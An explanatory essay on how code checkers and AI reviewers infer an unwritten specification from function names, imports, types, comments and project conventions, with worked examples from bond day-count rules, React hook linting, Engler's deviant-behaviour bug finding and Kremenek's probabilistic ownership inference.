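# Checking work against a specification inferred from names, imports and conventions

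## What a checker does when no one has written the specification

Software teams check new code before adding it to a product, and tools do a growing share of this checking. A linter scans the text of a program for suspicious patterns, a test generator runs the program on many inputs, and an AI code reviewer reads a proposed change and comments on it. All of these tools compare the code with some idea of what it should do. Teams occasionally write that idea down in full, but usually they write only a sentence or two, or nothing, and the tool has to infer the rest from the names in the code, the libraries it imports and the conventions of the project.

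The *artifact* is the work being checked, usually a function, a patch (a set of edits to existing code) or a whole program. The *checker* is any tool or model that passes or blocks an artifact. The *intended specification* is what the people responsible for the artifact meant it to do, whether or not they wrote it down, and the *inferred specification* is the checker's estimate of it. A *signal* is a feature of the artifact or its surroundings, such as a function's name, that gives evidence of intent without stating it in full. A *convention* is a regular practice in a language, framework or project, which a checker may treat as a rule. A checker makes a *false pass* when it accepts an artifact that violates the intended specification, and a *false block* when it rejects one that meets it.

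*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, points out that programmers have always built on other people's libraries after reading a short README file and a few function signatures, and have assumed the rest. A complete formal specification would in principle remove the guesswork, but for a messy real-world application it is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

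### The test oracle problem

Testing a program means supplying an input, running the program and judging the output. Machines do the first two well, but judging is harder because it requires knowing what the right output would have been. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of research from 1978 to 2012, Barr, Harman and colleagues call any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. They call the difficulty of making that separation the test oracle problem. In a 1981 passage that the software-testing site DevelopSense reproduces, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism", which might be a table, hand-calculated values or an informal description of the design. It has to be external because a program's output cannot be the standard for judging itself.

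Barr and colleagues formalize the idea with a perfect oracle, G, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases. A real oracle D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that any behaviour *a* it accepts is correct, so it makes no false passes. It is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts every correct behaviour, so it makes no false blocks. Usage varies in the research literature. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses "sound" for a specification that rejects no valid implementation, which rules out false blocks rather than false passes. "False positive" also varies, meaning a wrong acceptance in some studies and a false alarm in others.

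Researchers have found various ways to test software without an oracle that always gives the right answer. Of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 start from a formal specification. Another 245 derive an oracle from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the system, and a checker that infers its specification belongs with these. A further 76 look for obvious faults, especially crashes, and the last 56 deal with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge. Crash detection is attractive because it requires little knowledge of what the code is meant to do, but it can't catch errors in a function that always returns a plausible number.

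### One function, several verdicts

Here is such a function, in the programming language Python:

```python
def month_fraction(days):
    return days / 30
```

Whether `days / 30` is correct depends on what a month is. In much of the bond market, a month is 30 days. FINRA's *11620. Computation of Interest*, a rule for American securities dealers, treats every calendar month as 30 days and the year as 360. The period from 23 February to 3 March therefore counts as 10 days, although only 8 pass in an ordinary year. Under this convention, which traders call 30/360, `days / 30` is correct.

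The function is wrong for calendar months because it divides by 30. A landlord who charges $900 a month and uses it to work out each month's rent would bill $840 for a 28-day February and $930 for January. No other fixed divisor would work, because 28 days is all of February but only about nine-tenths of March. A calendar version would need the dates.

If a checker has only the function and its name, it reads "month" in the everyday sense, infers that the specification is "fraction of a calendar month", and blocks the code. If the file also imports a bond-pricing library, the 30/360 day-count convention becomes the better guess, and the checker passes the same code.

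Then let the checker look at the neighbouring files, and suppose that they all obtain `days` by subtracting one date from another. For the whole of January this gives 31, and the function returns 1.033 where the bond rule requires exactly 1. Rule G-33 of the MSRB, the board that writes rules for dealers in American municipal bonds, gives the count that 30/360 needs:

days = 360 × (Y2 − Y1) + 30 × (M2 − M1) + (D2 − D1)

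Y, M and D are the year, month and day of the two dates, with an adjustment for dates that fall on the 31st. Under 30/360, dividing by 30 is right only if the caller counted the days this way. So the checker blocks again, but now the defect is in the code that counts the days. This verdict could also change if the neighbouring files price short-term loans. The likely convention would then be Actual/360, which money markets use and which divides the actual number of days elapsed by 360. A twelfth of a 360-day year is 30 days, so 31/30 would be the right answer for January.

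Each of these verdicts follows correctly from the specification the checker inferred, but is wrong if the team intended a different one. If the team meant 30/360 and the checker inferred calendar months from the name, the result is a false block. If the team was calculating rents and had imported the bond library for an unrelated utility, the result is a false pass.

People in the bond trade have had the same problem. In 1982 a bank told the MSRB that some trades in municipal notes, for which the issuer may choose the day count, had gone wrong because one party used the wrong method. The board replied that sellers, who were more likely to know of an unusual day count, should tell buyers about it at the time of the trade.

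### Why the code alone cannot settle the matter

Every program meets the description "for every input, return what this program returns". A checker reading `month_fraction` can therefore explain the code in at least two ways. The author may have wanted days divided by 30 and made no mistake, or wanted calendar months and made one mistake. Running the function cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same output for every input and differ only on which outputs are correct.

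*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result about inferring what people want from what they do. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which encodes the agent's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Such a planner exists for any behaviour and any reward function, because a planner can be defined to produce π whatever the reward is.

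Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest pair (p, R) of planning method and goals does not reveal what an agent wants. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object in question. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, including an agent with no goals that acts by rote and a flawless agent whose only goal is to do exactly what it does. Every pair also has a twin (−p, −R) of about the same complexity, in which the agent wants the opposite and plans in reverse. To choose among these pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and how they tend to err, which observation cannot supply.

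The argument applies to code fairly directly. The intended specification corresponds to the reward function, the author's way of turning intent into code (mistakes included) to the planner, and the finished program to the behaviour. The flawless agent that wants exactly what it does becomes a flawless author who wanted exactly this code. That explanation is always close to the shortest one available, so a checker that chose explanations only for their shortness would have no grounds for blocking anything.

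The parallel weakens in two places. First, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are simple, given a reasonable choice of programming language for measuring simplicity, but they only conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex. They support the conjecture with qualitative arguments about how intricate human biases are. Second, the conjecture may well fail for a two-line function. "Calendar months, with one slip" is a short account too, so the sensible and absurd accounts might be about equally simple.

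The larger difference is that a checker can use evidence other than behaviour. Programmers also leave names, comments and imports, in words whose meanings other programmers share. Choosing a name is arguably behaviour too, and the theorem would then formally cover it. The checker's designer still has to supply the assumptions that make names informative, but these are modest, such as that a function's name usually describes its purpose or that most code is correct, and researchers can test them on projects where the intent is known.

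### What a proof can and cannot certify

Once a specification exists, comparing code with it can be fully automated. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, works with languages such as Dafny, in which a programmer writes conditions beside the code and an automatic prover checks that the code meets them for every possible input. But Lahiri argues that no algorithm can ensure that the conditions match what the user meant, because the user's intent is informal and the specification is formal.

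At the extreme, a specification whose only condition is `true` holds for every program, and the prover accepts it. Human reviewers can miss subtler failures. GPT-4 once wrote a specification for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Reviewers gave it the top grade of three, but an empty result satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the common elements.

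Lahiri caught the gap with a tool that takes example inputs with their correct outputs, alters the outputs, and counts how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. The specification with the gap scored 0.6 out of 1. The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications, and its scores on those mostly agreed with the human grades. But it depends on examples from people who know what the function is for, and people also make mistakes. In the same dataset, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

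Lahiri writes in the 2026 article that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". The article's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every copy of the repeated number removed. A prover could certify a program that does either. It could also certify that the output of `month_fraction`, times 30, equals `days` (rounding aside), but the landlord's February bill would still be $60 short. Only someone who knows what the function is for can catch that error, so some tools ask users to confirm a specification before relying on it.

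### Why the problem has grown

Lahiri gives two reasons why AI-written code widens the gap between what users mean and what programs do. AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and the code tends to look right and pass a few tests even where it departs from the request. Industry figures support at least the first reason. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, changes per developer per month rose 51% and significant lines of code per human-landed change rose 106%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

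Tools now do some of the checking. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code with some autonomy) to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. The engineer Addy Osmani used to recommend reviewing every generated line, but in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) he holds that agents can do much of the reviewing, provided that a person owns the decision to ship each change.

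Whether people review AI agents' work less than other people's depends on what one counts. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that await merging) by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. But in repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. Among pull requests that got a review, 25% of the human-written ones were reviewed by people alone, compared with 8% of the agents'.

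*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different GitHub sample over time. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. However, 40% of agent pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had set the agent to work, while 21.5% of human pull requests were reviewed only by their own author. The developer knows the purpose of the request, but an AI reviewer without access to that information has to infer it.

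## What names, imports and conventions reveal about intent

A reviewer without the developer's explanation still has the text of the code and the surrounding files. Tools used this material long before language models existed, and several studies have measured how well it works. Most of the signals are easy to extract, but each fails in a different way, and the developer controls nearly all of them.

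### Function names

A function's name is often the shortest statement of its purpose. A tool can easily split a name such as `parseXMLNode` into words at its capitals, but working out what behaviour the words imply is harder, because no dictionary defines `find` or `get` for programmers. *Debugging Method Names* (Høst and Østvold, 2009) derived the meanings from how programmers generally use the words, based on 1,090,982 methods (functions that belong to a class) from 100 Java applications and libraries.

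They first tagged each word in a name as a verb, noun, adjective and so on, so that `isEmpty` and `isValid` both matched the pattern "is-adjective". They then reduced each method's compiled code to a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it returns a boolean (true or false), writes to a field, contains a loop or throws an exception. For each name pattern *p* and attribute *a* they computed a frequency:

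ξ = (methods matching *p* that have *a*) / (all methods matching *p*)

The rules come from comparing this value with the values for other patterns. If it is in the lowest 2.5%, the attribute is "inappropriate" for methods with that name. Values from 2.5% to 5% are labeled "reconsider", and those at the very bottom "forbidden". The same thresholds apply at the top of the range to attributes that a method lacks. A pattern got rules only if it occurred in at least half of the applications and covered at least 100 methods, which prevented one project's habits from determining what a word meant.

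Nine rules apply to methods whose names begin with `contains`. One forbids returning nothing, another treats returning anything but a boolean as inappropriate, and under a third, the programmer should reconsider if the method writes to a field. AspectJ, an extension of Java, had a method called `containsField` that searched for a field by name and returned the field itself. The method broke three of the nine rules, and the analysis suggested the verb `find` instead.

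In most of the applications, under 2% of the methods covered by the rules broke one. In the programming environment Eclipse, 1.03% did, or about 930 methods. Six applications from outside the original collection had similar rates, between 1.35% and 2.65%, so the rules seem to apply to new code too. Høst and Østvold then checked 50 randomly chosen reported violations and disagreed with 30% of them, mainly those involving slightly complicated getters and methods that also wrote to a log. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to over two-fifths. They did not try to count the bad names that the rules missed.

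Rules mined from a majority also penalise people who name things better than the majority. The testing framework JUnit had a rate of 3.50%, which Høst and Østvold put down to its developers' efforts to improve on common usage. The attributes are also coarse. They record whether a method loops or returns a boolean, but no arithmetic, so the rules would treat a Java version of `month_fraction` the same whether it divided by 30, 31 or 365.

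*Evaluating ChatGPT's Ability to Detect Naming Bugs in Java Methods* (Nishiura, Matsutomo and Monden, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on 1,268 Java methods, half of them with names that developers had later replaced. When asked directly whether a name was clear, the models were right about half the time, no better than chance. Accuracy reached 62% when the researchers hid the name, asked the model to suggest one, and reported a mismatch if the first words of the two names differed. This best setting caught 82% of the bad names, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 59% of the good ones.

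Both models are far behind the best current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The advantage of predicting a name over asking for a verdict may persist in newer models. Comparing the first words of names is a crude test. Høst and Østvold found that programmers use `create` and `new` almost interchangeably, so a checker that treats such a difference as a fault will make many false blocks.

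### Variable names that do not fit

A name can also be wrong at the place where the code uses it, even if it is a perfectly good name. Take this line:

```python
area = width * width
```

The line `area = width * width` runs without an error, and it is correct for a square. If the surrounding lines also define a `height` that nothing uses, the second `width` is probably a slip. Compilers can't catch this, because both variables exist and both hold numbers.

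*WitheredLeaf* (2024), presented at the ASE 2025 software-engineering conference as *LineBreaker*, looks for such slips. It hides one name in the code and has a language model predict the missing name from the context. If the prediction differs from what the programmer wrote, the tool passes the case to a more demanding analysis, which therefore examines only the suspicious places.

According to *WitheredLeaf*, slips of this kind can go unnoticed for years. Tests and static analysis often miss them because whether a name is right depends on its context. But predicting names from context can also fail. Where two names would work equally well, the model may predict the one the programmer didn't choose. If the programmer has made the same mistake throughout a file, the model predicts the wrong name and the tool doesn't flag it. In `month_fraction`, `days` is the name one would expect from the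 context.

### Imports, and the step from capability to purpose

An import gives a file access to a library's capabilities. Python's `socket` module opens network connections, `pathlib` works with files, and `hashlib` computes cryptographic hashes of data. A tool can list the imports by parsing the file, without running it, and look up each library in a table of capabilities.

Inferring purpose from capability takes more guesswork. A program that imports `hashlib` may be protecting passwords or just naming cached files, and a fast hash that suits file naming would be a serious flaw in password protection. The list of capabilities isn't fully reliable either. Files import libraries they never use, and a program can load a library at run time under a name no parser sees. An import may also be too broad to show which capability the program uses. For example, Android's `TelephonyManager` class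 has one method that returns the user's phone number and another that returns only the type of data connection.

In *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (2014), Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues present CHABADA, a tool that finds Android apps that use capabilities unusual for apps with similar descriptions. It looks at individual calls rather than whole classes. The team gathered 22,521 free apps from Google's app store and ran a topic model on their descriptions to find groups of words that tend to occur together. A clustering algorithm then sorted the apps into 32 clusters, such as "weather" and "navigation and travel".

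Within each cluster, CHABADA recorded which permission-protected Android functions each app called, such as those that read the phone's location or send text messages. It then used a one-class support vector machine, which learns what normal cases look like without examples of bad ones, to rank the apps by their distance from the norm.

One outlier was a guide to London restaurants. Travel apps usually need the phone's location and the internet, but this one also retrieved the user's accounts, device identifier and phone number, and sent them to an advertising service. Its description didn't mention this. If it had, the app would have been in the "advertisements" cluster, where such behaviour is normal.

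One of the researchers examined the five strongest outliers from each cluster, 160 in all, and judged 26% malicious, 13% dubious and 61% benign. In a second test, the team mixed 172 known malicious apps with benign ones. CHABADA missed 44% of the malicious apps (false passes) and flagged 16% of the benign ones (false blocks). The test contained about 13 benign apps for every malicious one, so nearly four-fifths of the flagged apps were benign.

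The tool wrongly blocks too many apps for automatic use, but taking each app's purpose into account made the same interface calls much better evidence. When Gorla and colleagues put all the apps in one cluster, detection fell from 56% to 24%, while false blocks stayed almost level at 15%.

CHABADA can detect whether an app's behaviour is common among similar apps, but not whether it is good, so it blocked some apps wrongly. It flagged SoundCloud for recording audio, which makes sense for an app on which musicians publish their work. It also flagged two poker games because they collected no sensitive data, while many apps in their cluster did.

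### Types and base classes

Types show what kinds of values a function takes and returns. In a language like Java they are unusually trustworthy, because the compiler rejects code that contradicts them. A base class or interface adds obligations. For example, any Java class that implements `Iterable` must have an `iterator` method, and the compiler will not let that method declare that it throws a checked exception, an error that callers have to handle.

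Høst and Østvold found a class in Java's enterprise edition, `Registry`, whose `iterator` method exposes an iterator although the class doesn't declare itself `Iterable`. The code compiles, but their mined rules flagged it because `iterator` methods almost never do this. A checker should treat a matching method name differently from a declaration, because only the declaration commits the class to the interface.

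Even a declared contract has parts that no compiler checks. Java's documentation requires `equals` to be symmetric, so that if *a* equals *b*, then *b* equals *a*. In JXTA, a Java networking library, the `equals` method of a `Value` object could return true for a string whose own `equals` method returned false for that object. The mined rules flagged the method indirectly, because it created a new `Value` during the comparison. They produced no better name for it, which was correct because the error was in the code rather than the name.

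Types also tend to be broad. An integer type for `days` excludes a date or text, but it allows both 30 and 31 for January. Python's type annotations are weaker still because Python doesn't enforce them at runtime, so a wrong one can survive for years unless the team uses a separate type checker.

### Docstrings and comments

A docstring, the comment at the top of a function that describes it, can state intent more fully than any other signal. The docstring "Fraction of a month under 30/360" would have prevented most of the confusion over `month_fraction`. A parser can collect docstrings as easily as names, but a tool needs language processing to turn a sentence into something it can check. Gorla and colleagues describe an earlier tool, iComment, that handled a narrow class of rules, mostly about the order and nesting of calls, for example that one function must not call another. When a comment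 and the code disagreed, either could be wrong.

Comments go wrong mainly because a programmer can change the code without updating them and the program will still run. But a comment can still help when other signals conflict. In AspectJ, the comment above `containsField` correctly described the return value as the field object, or null if there was none. Because the comment and the code agreed, the name was probably the mistake.

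Longer descriptions can also mislead, since the subject that takes up the most words may not be the main one. CHABADA put a popular keyboard app in the "language" cluster because over half of its description dealt with language support. A racing game whose brief description mentioned several languages ended up there too.

### File location and common practice

A file's path is quick to read and can change the verdict on its contents. Code under `tests/` may contain wrong values on purpose, and if `month_fraction` sat in a folder called `rent/`, few people would defend it as bond arithmetic. But people file things carelessly, and they leave files in place when their purpose changes. App store categories offer a loose comparison, as they were informative but less so than app descriptions. When Gorla and colleagues grouped apps by category instead of by description, CHABADA's detection rate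 fell from 56% to 47%, with no fewer false blocks.

A tool finds out what a project usually does by counting. If 40 of the 41 files that calculate interest call the same day-count function, the remaining file is worth checking, but it may be a justified exception or the only file that someone has already updated. Copies can also distort the count. Høst and Østvold had to remove many near-identical generated `parse` methods because they skewed the rules for that word. If a project keeps generated code in its own folder, the file path can help identify such copies.

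### Conventions that software enforces

A count of how often programmers follow a convention shows what they tend to do. Tools enforce some conventions by rejecting code that breaks them, and a checker can rely on those much more heavily once it has confirmed that the project has the tool turned on.

The existence of a linter rule does not show that a team intends to follow it. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified the 1,551 rules of five popular Python linters. Style conventions made up 25% and "best practice" another 47%, so nearly three-quarters of the rules concern how code ought to look or work rather than definite errors. More than half of the rules (56%) exist in only one of the five linters, and none exists in all of them. In 3,094 GitHub projects, teams varied in the rules they enabled,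 but for most of the linters the rules they turned off were mainly style rules. A checker that enforces a style rule the team has disabled will wrongly block code, which it could avoid by reading the configuration file.

React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces, has a naming convention that tools enforce. A *hook* is a function that gives a component, a piece of the interface, access to features such as stored data. React's *Rules of Hooks* forbid calling hooks inside conditions or loops, because React keeps track of hooks by the order of the calls. To apply this rule, a linter identifies a function as a hook if its name begins with `use` followed by a capital letter.

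React's *Reusing Logic with Custom Hooks* explains that a linter set up for React, not React itself, enforces the `use` prefix on hook names. If a programmer renames the hook `useOnlineStatus` to `getOnlineStatus`, the linter rejects the hook calls inside it, because only hooks and components may call hooks. Programmers therefore have a reason to keep the names accurate, and a reader who sees `getColor()` can be fairly sure that it contains no React state.

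The rule still blocks some correct code and misses some errors. Ramda, a general-purpose JavaScript library, has a function called `useWith` that has nothing to do with React. Lightrun's *Lint rule for hooks report error for non hook function* reproduces a complaint from a developer who legitimately called it outside any component and got an error saying that the "React Hook" could not be called there. React's documentation gives a similar example, `useSorted`, which only sorts a list. Calling it inside a condition would be harmless, but the linter would report an error, so the documentation recommends renaming it `getSorted`.

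A false pass takes one line:

```jsx
import { useState as state } from "react";
```

When a programmer imports React's built-in `useState` hook as `state`, calling `state(0)` inside a condition still breaks React's rule against calling hooks conditionally. But a linter that recognizes hooks by their `use` prefix treats `state` as an ordinary function and misses the violation. React Doctor's *hook-import-rename-loses-use-prefix*, a page in that independent linter's documentation, describes a separate check that warns about such imports.

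The import statements, unlike the names, show that `state` is React's `useState` and that `useWith` comes from Ramda. The Ramda import is weaker evidence, because many libraries other than React also supply hooks. To be sure that `useWith` isn't one, the tool would have to know Ramda or inspect the function.

Inspecting the function can also mislead. React's documentation approves of a function called `useAuth` that for now only returns a fixed test user, with a comment saying that a hook call will replace that line later. The author named the function for what it will do, and wants callers to follow the rules for hooks from the start. Someone who checked only the current code would conclude that the function shouldn't have the `use` prefix.

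### Checking each signal cheaply

Few of these signals take much work to check. A second look at the same project is often enough, and asking the author can wait until that fails.

| Signal | What it suggests | Usual failure | Cheapest way to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | The job the function does and the kind of result it returns | The code changed and the name didn't, or the word has several accepted meanings | Read two or three places that call the function and see how they use the result |
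| Variable name | Which value belongs at this point | Two names fit equally well, or the same slip runs through the whole file | Look for a similar variable that the code defines but never uses |
| Import | What the code is able to do, and more loosely what it is for | The file doesn't use the library, or uses it for a side task | Find the calls that actually use the library |
| Type or base class | The kinds of value allowed, and obligations to other code | The type is too broad, or the compiler checks only the form of the contract | Run the type checker, then test one obligation, such as symmetry |
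| Docstring or comment | The purpose, units and special cases in the author's words | It describes an older version of the code | Compare the dates of the last changes to the comment and to the code |
| File location | The part of the product that the code serves, and whether it is test or generated code | Someone misfiled the code or gave it a new use | Check which other parts of the project import the file |
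| Common practice in the project | How the team expects this kind of job to be done | The majority is out of date, copies inflate the count, or the exception is deliberate | Leave out generated files, count again and look at the most recent examples |
| Enforced convention | A rule that the team has chosen to apply | The tool is switched off, or a renamed import gets past it | Read the linter's configuration and follow the import to its source |

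## Combining weak signals into a probable specification

A checker often has several signals about the same code, any of which may be wrong, so it must weigh them. Researchers at Stanford University published two methods for doing this in the 2000s. The first counts how often programmers follow a possible rule. The second multiplies evidence from behaviour, names and prior expectation to get a probability for each possible specification.

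### Beliefs that code implies

In 2001, Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, looked for errors in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD without first writing down the rules that the code should follow. There were far too many rules, and hardly anyone had documented them. So the team worked out what the programmers must have believed when they wrote each line, and looked for beliefs that clashed. Here is an example from Linux, slightly shortened:

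```c
if (card == NULL) {
    printk("capidrv-%d: ...", card->contrnr);
}
```

The first line tests whether the pointer `card` is null, meaning that it refers to nothing. The code inside the braces runs only when `card` is null, but the error message there reads a field of `card`, which makes sense only if the pointer is valid. Trying to print the message therefore crashes the system.

Engler and colleagues call these MUST beliefs, because the line would be pointless or dangerous if its author didn't hold them. When two MUST beliefs about the same thing contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a tool can report the contradiction without determining which. A checker for the pattern above found 79 errors in Linux and made 26 false reports. Another, for code that uses a pointer before testing it, found 102 errors and made 4 false reports.

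Nearly all the false reports came from macros, fragments of code that the compiler pastes in wherever a programmer invokes them. A macro may test a pointer because some other caller needs the test, so the test doesn't reflect what the person who wrote the surrounding lines believed. A real contradiction may also be harmless. If a programmer tests a pointer that can never be null, the test is redundant, but the program still does what the team intended.

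Other code only suggests a belief. If a call to function `a` comes before a call to function `b`, the programmer may think the two belong together, or the order may be a coincidence. Engler and colleagues call these MAY beliefs and look for them with rule templates, such as "`<a>` must be paired with `<b>`" or "lock `<l>` protects variable `<v>`". (A lock prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.) Their tool fills the slots with names from the code, provisionally treats each result as a rule, and counts how often the code follows it.

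### Ranking the possible rules

Most of the rules that a template generates are coincidences. To sort them, Engler and colleagues use the z statistic for proportions:

z(n, e) = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here *n* is the number of places where the rule applies, *e* is the number where the code follows it, and p₀ is an expected rate of agreement, for which they typically use 0.9. The result is the distance between the observed rate and p₀, in standard errors. If a rule applies 1,000 times and the code breaks it once, then

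z = (0.999 − 0.9) / √(0.09/1000) = 0.099 / 0.0095 ≈ 10.4

With one violation in four uses, the score is much lower:

z = (0.75 − 0.9) / √(0.09/4) = −0.15 / 0.15 = −1.0

The single exception to the first rule is probably a bug, and the second rule is probably not a real rule. Plain percentages would ignore the amount of evidence. A rule that the code follows the only time it applies has a 100% record but a z score of only 0.33. The day-count convention, which 40 of the project's 41 files follow by calling the same function, scores 1.6, far below the first rule's 10.4.

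One place in the code can sometimes be better evidence than the count. In one of Engler's invented examples, the code uses a variable four times, three of them while holding a lock, which gives the score of −1.0 above. But in one place, it is the only variable the programmer touches between taking the lock and releasing it. Since a lock has to protect something, that place alone is strong evidence that the lock protects this variable.

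Engler's team tried treating every rule above a chosen cut-off as real, but gave this up because the results depended too much on the cut-off. *How to find lots of bugs in real code*, a set of slides by Engler, Chelf and colleagues, calls this approach a "HUGE mistake". The slides list possible rules of the form "this function frees the memory it receives, so nobody may use that memory afterwards". The published scores fit p₀ = 0.5 rather than 0.9, so the table gives both.

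| Function | Places checked | Violations | z on the slides | z with p₀ = 0.9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `kfree` | 2,623 | 60 | 48.87 | 13.2 | Real rule, real bugs |
| `page_cache_release` | 117 | 3 | 10.3 | 2.7 | False |
| `dev_kfree_skb` | 109 | 4 | 9.67 | 2.2 | Real rule, real bugs |
| `cmd_free`, second argument | 18 | 1 | 3.77 | 0.6 | Real rule, real bug |

Any cut-off low enough to keep `cmd_free` also admits the false rule above it. The `cmd_free` bug was serious because the driver freed the same memory twice, and an ordinary user could trigger the error at will. Engler and colleagues therefore rank the violations rather than accept or reject the rules. A person reads from the top of the list and stops when too many of the reports are false.

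Used this way, the rule about freed memory revealed 23 errors in Linux and produced 11 false reports. A template for functions whose results should be checked for failure revealed 195 errors and produced 37 false reports across the two systems. These counts cover only the part of the list that somebody read, and the proportion of false reports would be higher further down.

Engler and colleagues also used naming conventions, which they describe as "latent specifications". To keep the number of candidates manageable, they considered only functions with suggestive names, such as those containing "free" or "dealloc". This saves a lot of computing, but the checker misses any misuse of a function that frees memory under an unhelpful name.

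### Scoring whole specifications

The 2001 method scores each rule separately, although rules often depend on one another. If one function opens a file, some other function presumably closes it. In 2006, Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, in *From Uncertainty to Belief*, proposed a way to score all the rules together, and to use names as evidence instead of as a filter. Their main example is three lines of C:

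```c
FILE *fp = fopen("myfile.txt", "r");
fread(buffer, n, 1000, fp);
fclose(fp);
```

In C, `fopen` opens a file, `fread` reads from it and `fclose` closes it. Suppose a checker has to infer which function is responsible for releasing the file, without a specification of these functions. A function *returns ownership* if its caller must ensure that the result is released. A function *claims ownership* if it takes over that duty, usually by releasing the resource itself. The code is correct if it claims each owned resource exactly once and doesn't use it afterwards. Claiming a resource that the caller never owned is a bug.

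There are three yes-or-no questions here: whether `fopen` returns ownership, whether `fread` claims it and whether `fclose` claims it. They give eight possible specifications. Kremenek and colleagues score each one with *factors*, numbers that are higher for more believable answers. They multiply the factors and divide by the total over all the specifications, so that the results add up to 1:

P(A) = (1/Z) × f₁(A₁) × f₂(A₂) × …

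A is a complete specification, each Aᵢ is the part of it that factor fᵢ depends on, and Z is the total.

The behaviour factor is 0.9 if the three lines are free of bugs under the specification and 0.1 if they aren't, which assumes that about one place in ten contains a bug. The other factors are prior beliefs. For `fopen`, returning ownership gets 0.8 and not returning it gets 0.2. For `fread` and `fclose`, claiming ownership gets 0.3 and not claiming it gets 0.7. The priors favour returning ownership because if no function ever returned or claimed it, no code could break the specification and the checker would never catch a bug.

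| `fopen` returns | `fread` claims | `fclose` claims | Behaviour | `fopen` prior | `fread` prior | `fclose` prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0.483 |
| no | no | no | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.282 |
| yes | no | no | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.125 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
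| yes | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| no | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| no | yes | no | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The products add up to 0.313, so the correct specification, in the first row, has a probability of 0.151/0.313 = 0.483. It is the most likely specification, but still slightly less likely than not. Adding up the rows that share a single answer gives the probability of that answer. `fopen` returns ownership with a probability of about 0.7, and `fclose` claims it with a probability of only 0.52. That is a reasonable amount of confidence to get from three lines of code and some rough guesses.

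### Adding the names

The calculation so far does not use function names. Kremenek and colleagues add them through keyword factors. If a function's name contains a word such as "alloc" or "open", an extra factor raises the probability that the function returns ownership. A name without a keyword gets no extra factor because, in their experience, the absence of a keyword is weak evidence.

The paper doesn't work through the file example with names, so the weights here are invented. Suppose the word "open" multiplies a specification's score by 0.8 if `fopen` returns ownership and by 0.2 if it doesn't, and "close" does the same for `fclose` claiming ownership. The correct specification's score is then multiplied by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and that of its main rival, in which nobody owns anything, by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the two functions instead had misleading names, perhaps containing words that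 this project normally uses for borrowing and saving a file, the weights would be reversed, giving the correct specification 0.04 and its rival 0.64.

| Specification (`fopen` returns, `fread` claims, `fclose` claims) | Product without names | Accurate names | Probability | Misleading names | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no, yes | 0.1512 | × 0.64 | 0.842 | × 0.04 | 0.080 |
| no, no, no | 0.0882 | × 0.04 | 0.031 | × 0.64 | 0.749 |
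| yes, no, no | 0.0392 | × 0.16 | 0.055 | × 0.16 | 0.083 |
| yes, yes, no | 0.0168 | × 0.16 | 0.023 | × 0.16 | 0.036 |
| yes, yes, yes | 0.0072 | × 0.64 | 0.040 | × 0.04 | 0.004 |
| no, no, yes | 0.0042 | × 0.16 | 0.006 | × 0.16 | 0.009 |
| no, yes, no | 0.0042 | × 0.04 | 0.001 | × 0.64 | 0.036 |
| no, yes, yes | 0.0018 | × 0.16 | 0.003 | × 0.16 | 0.004 |

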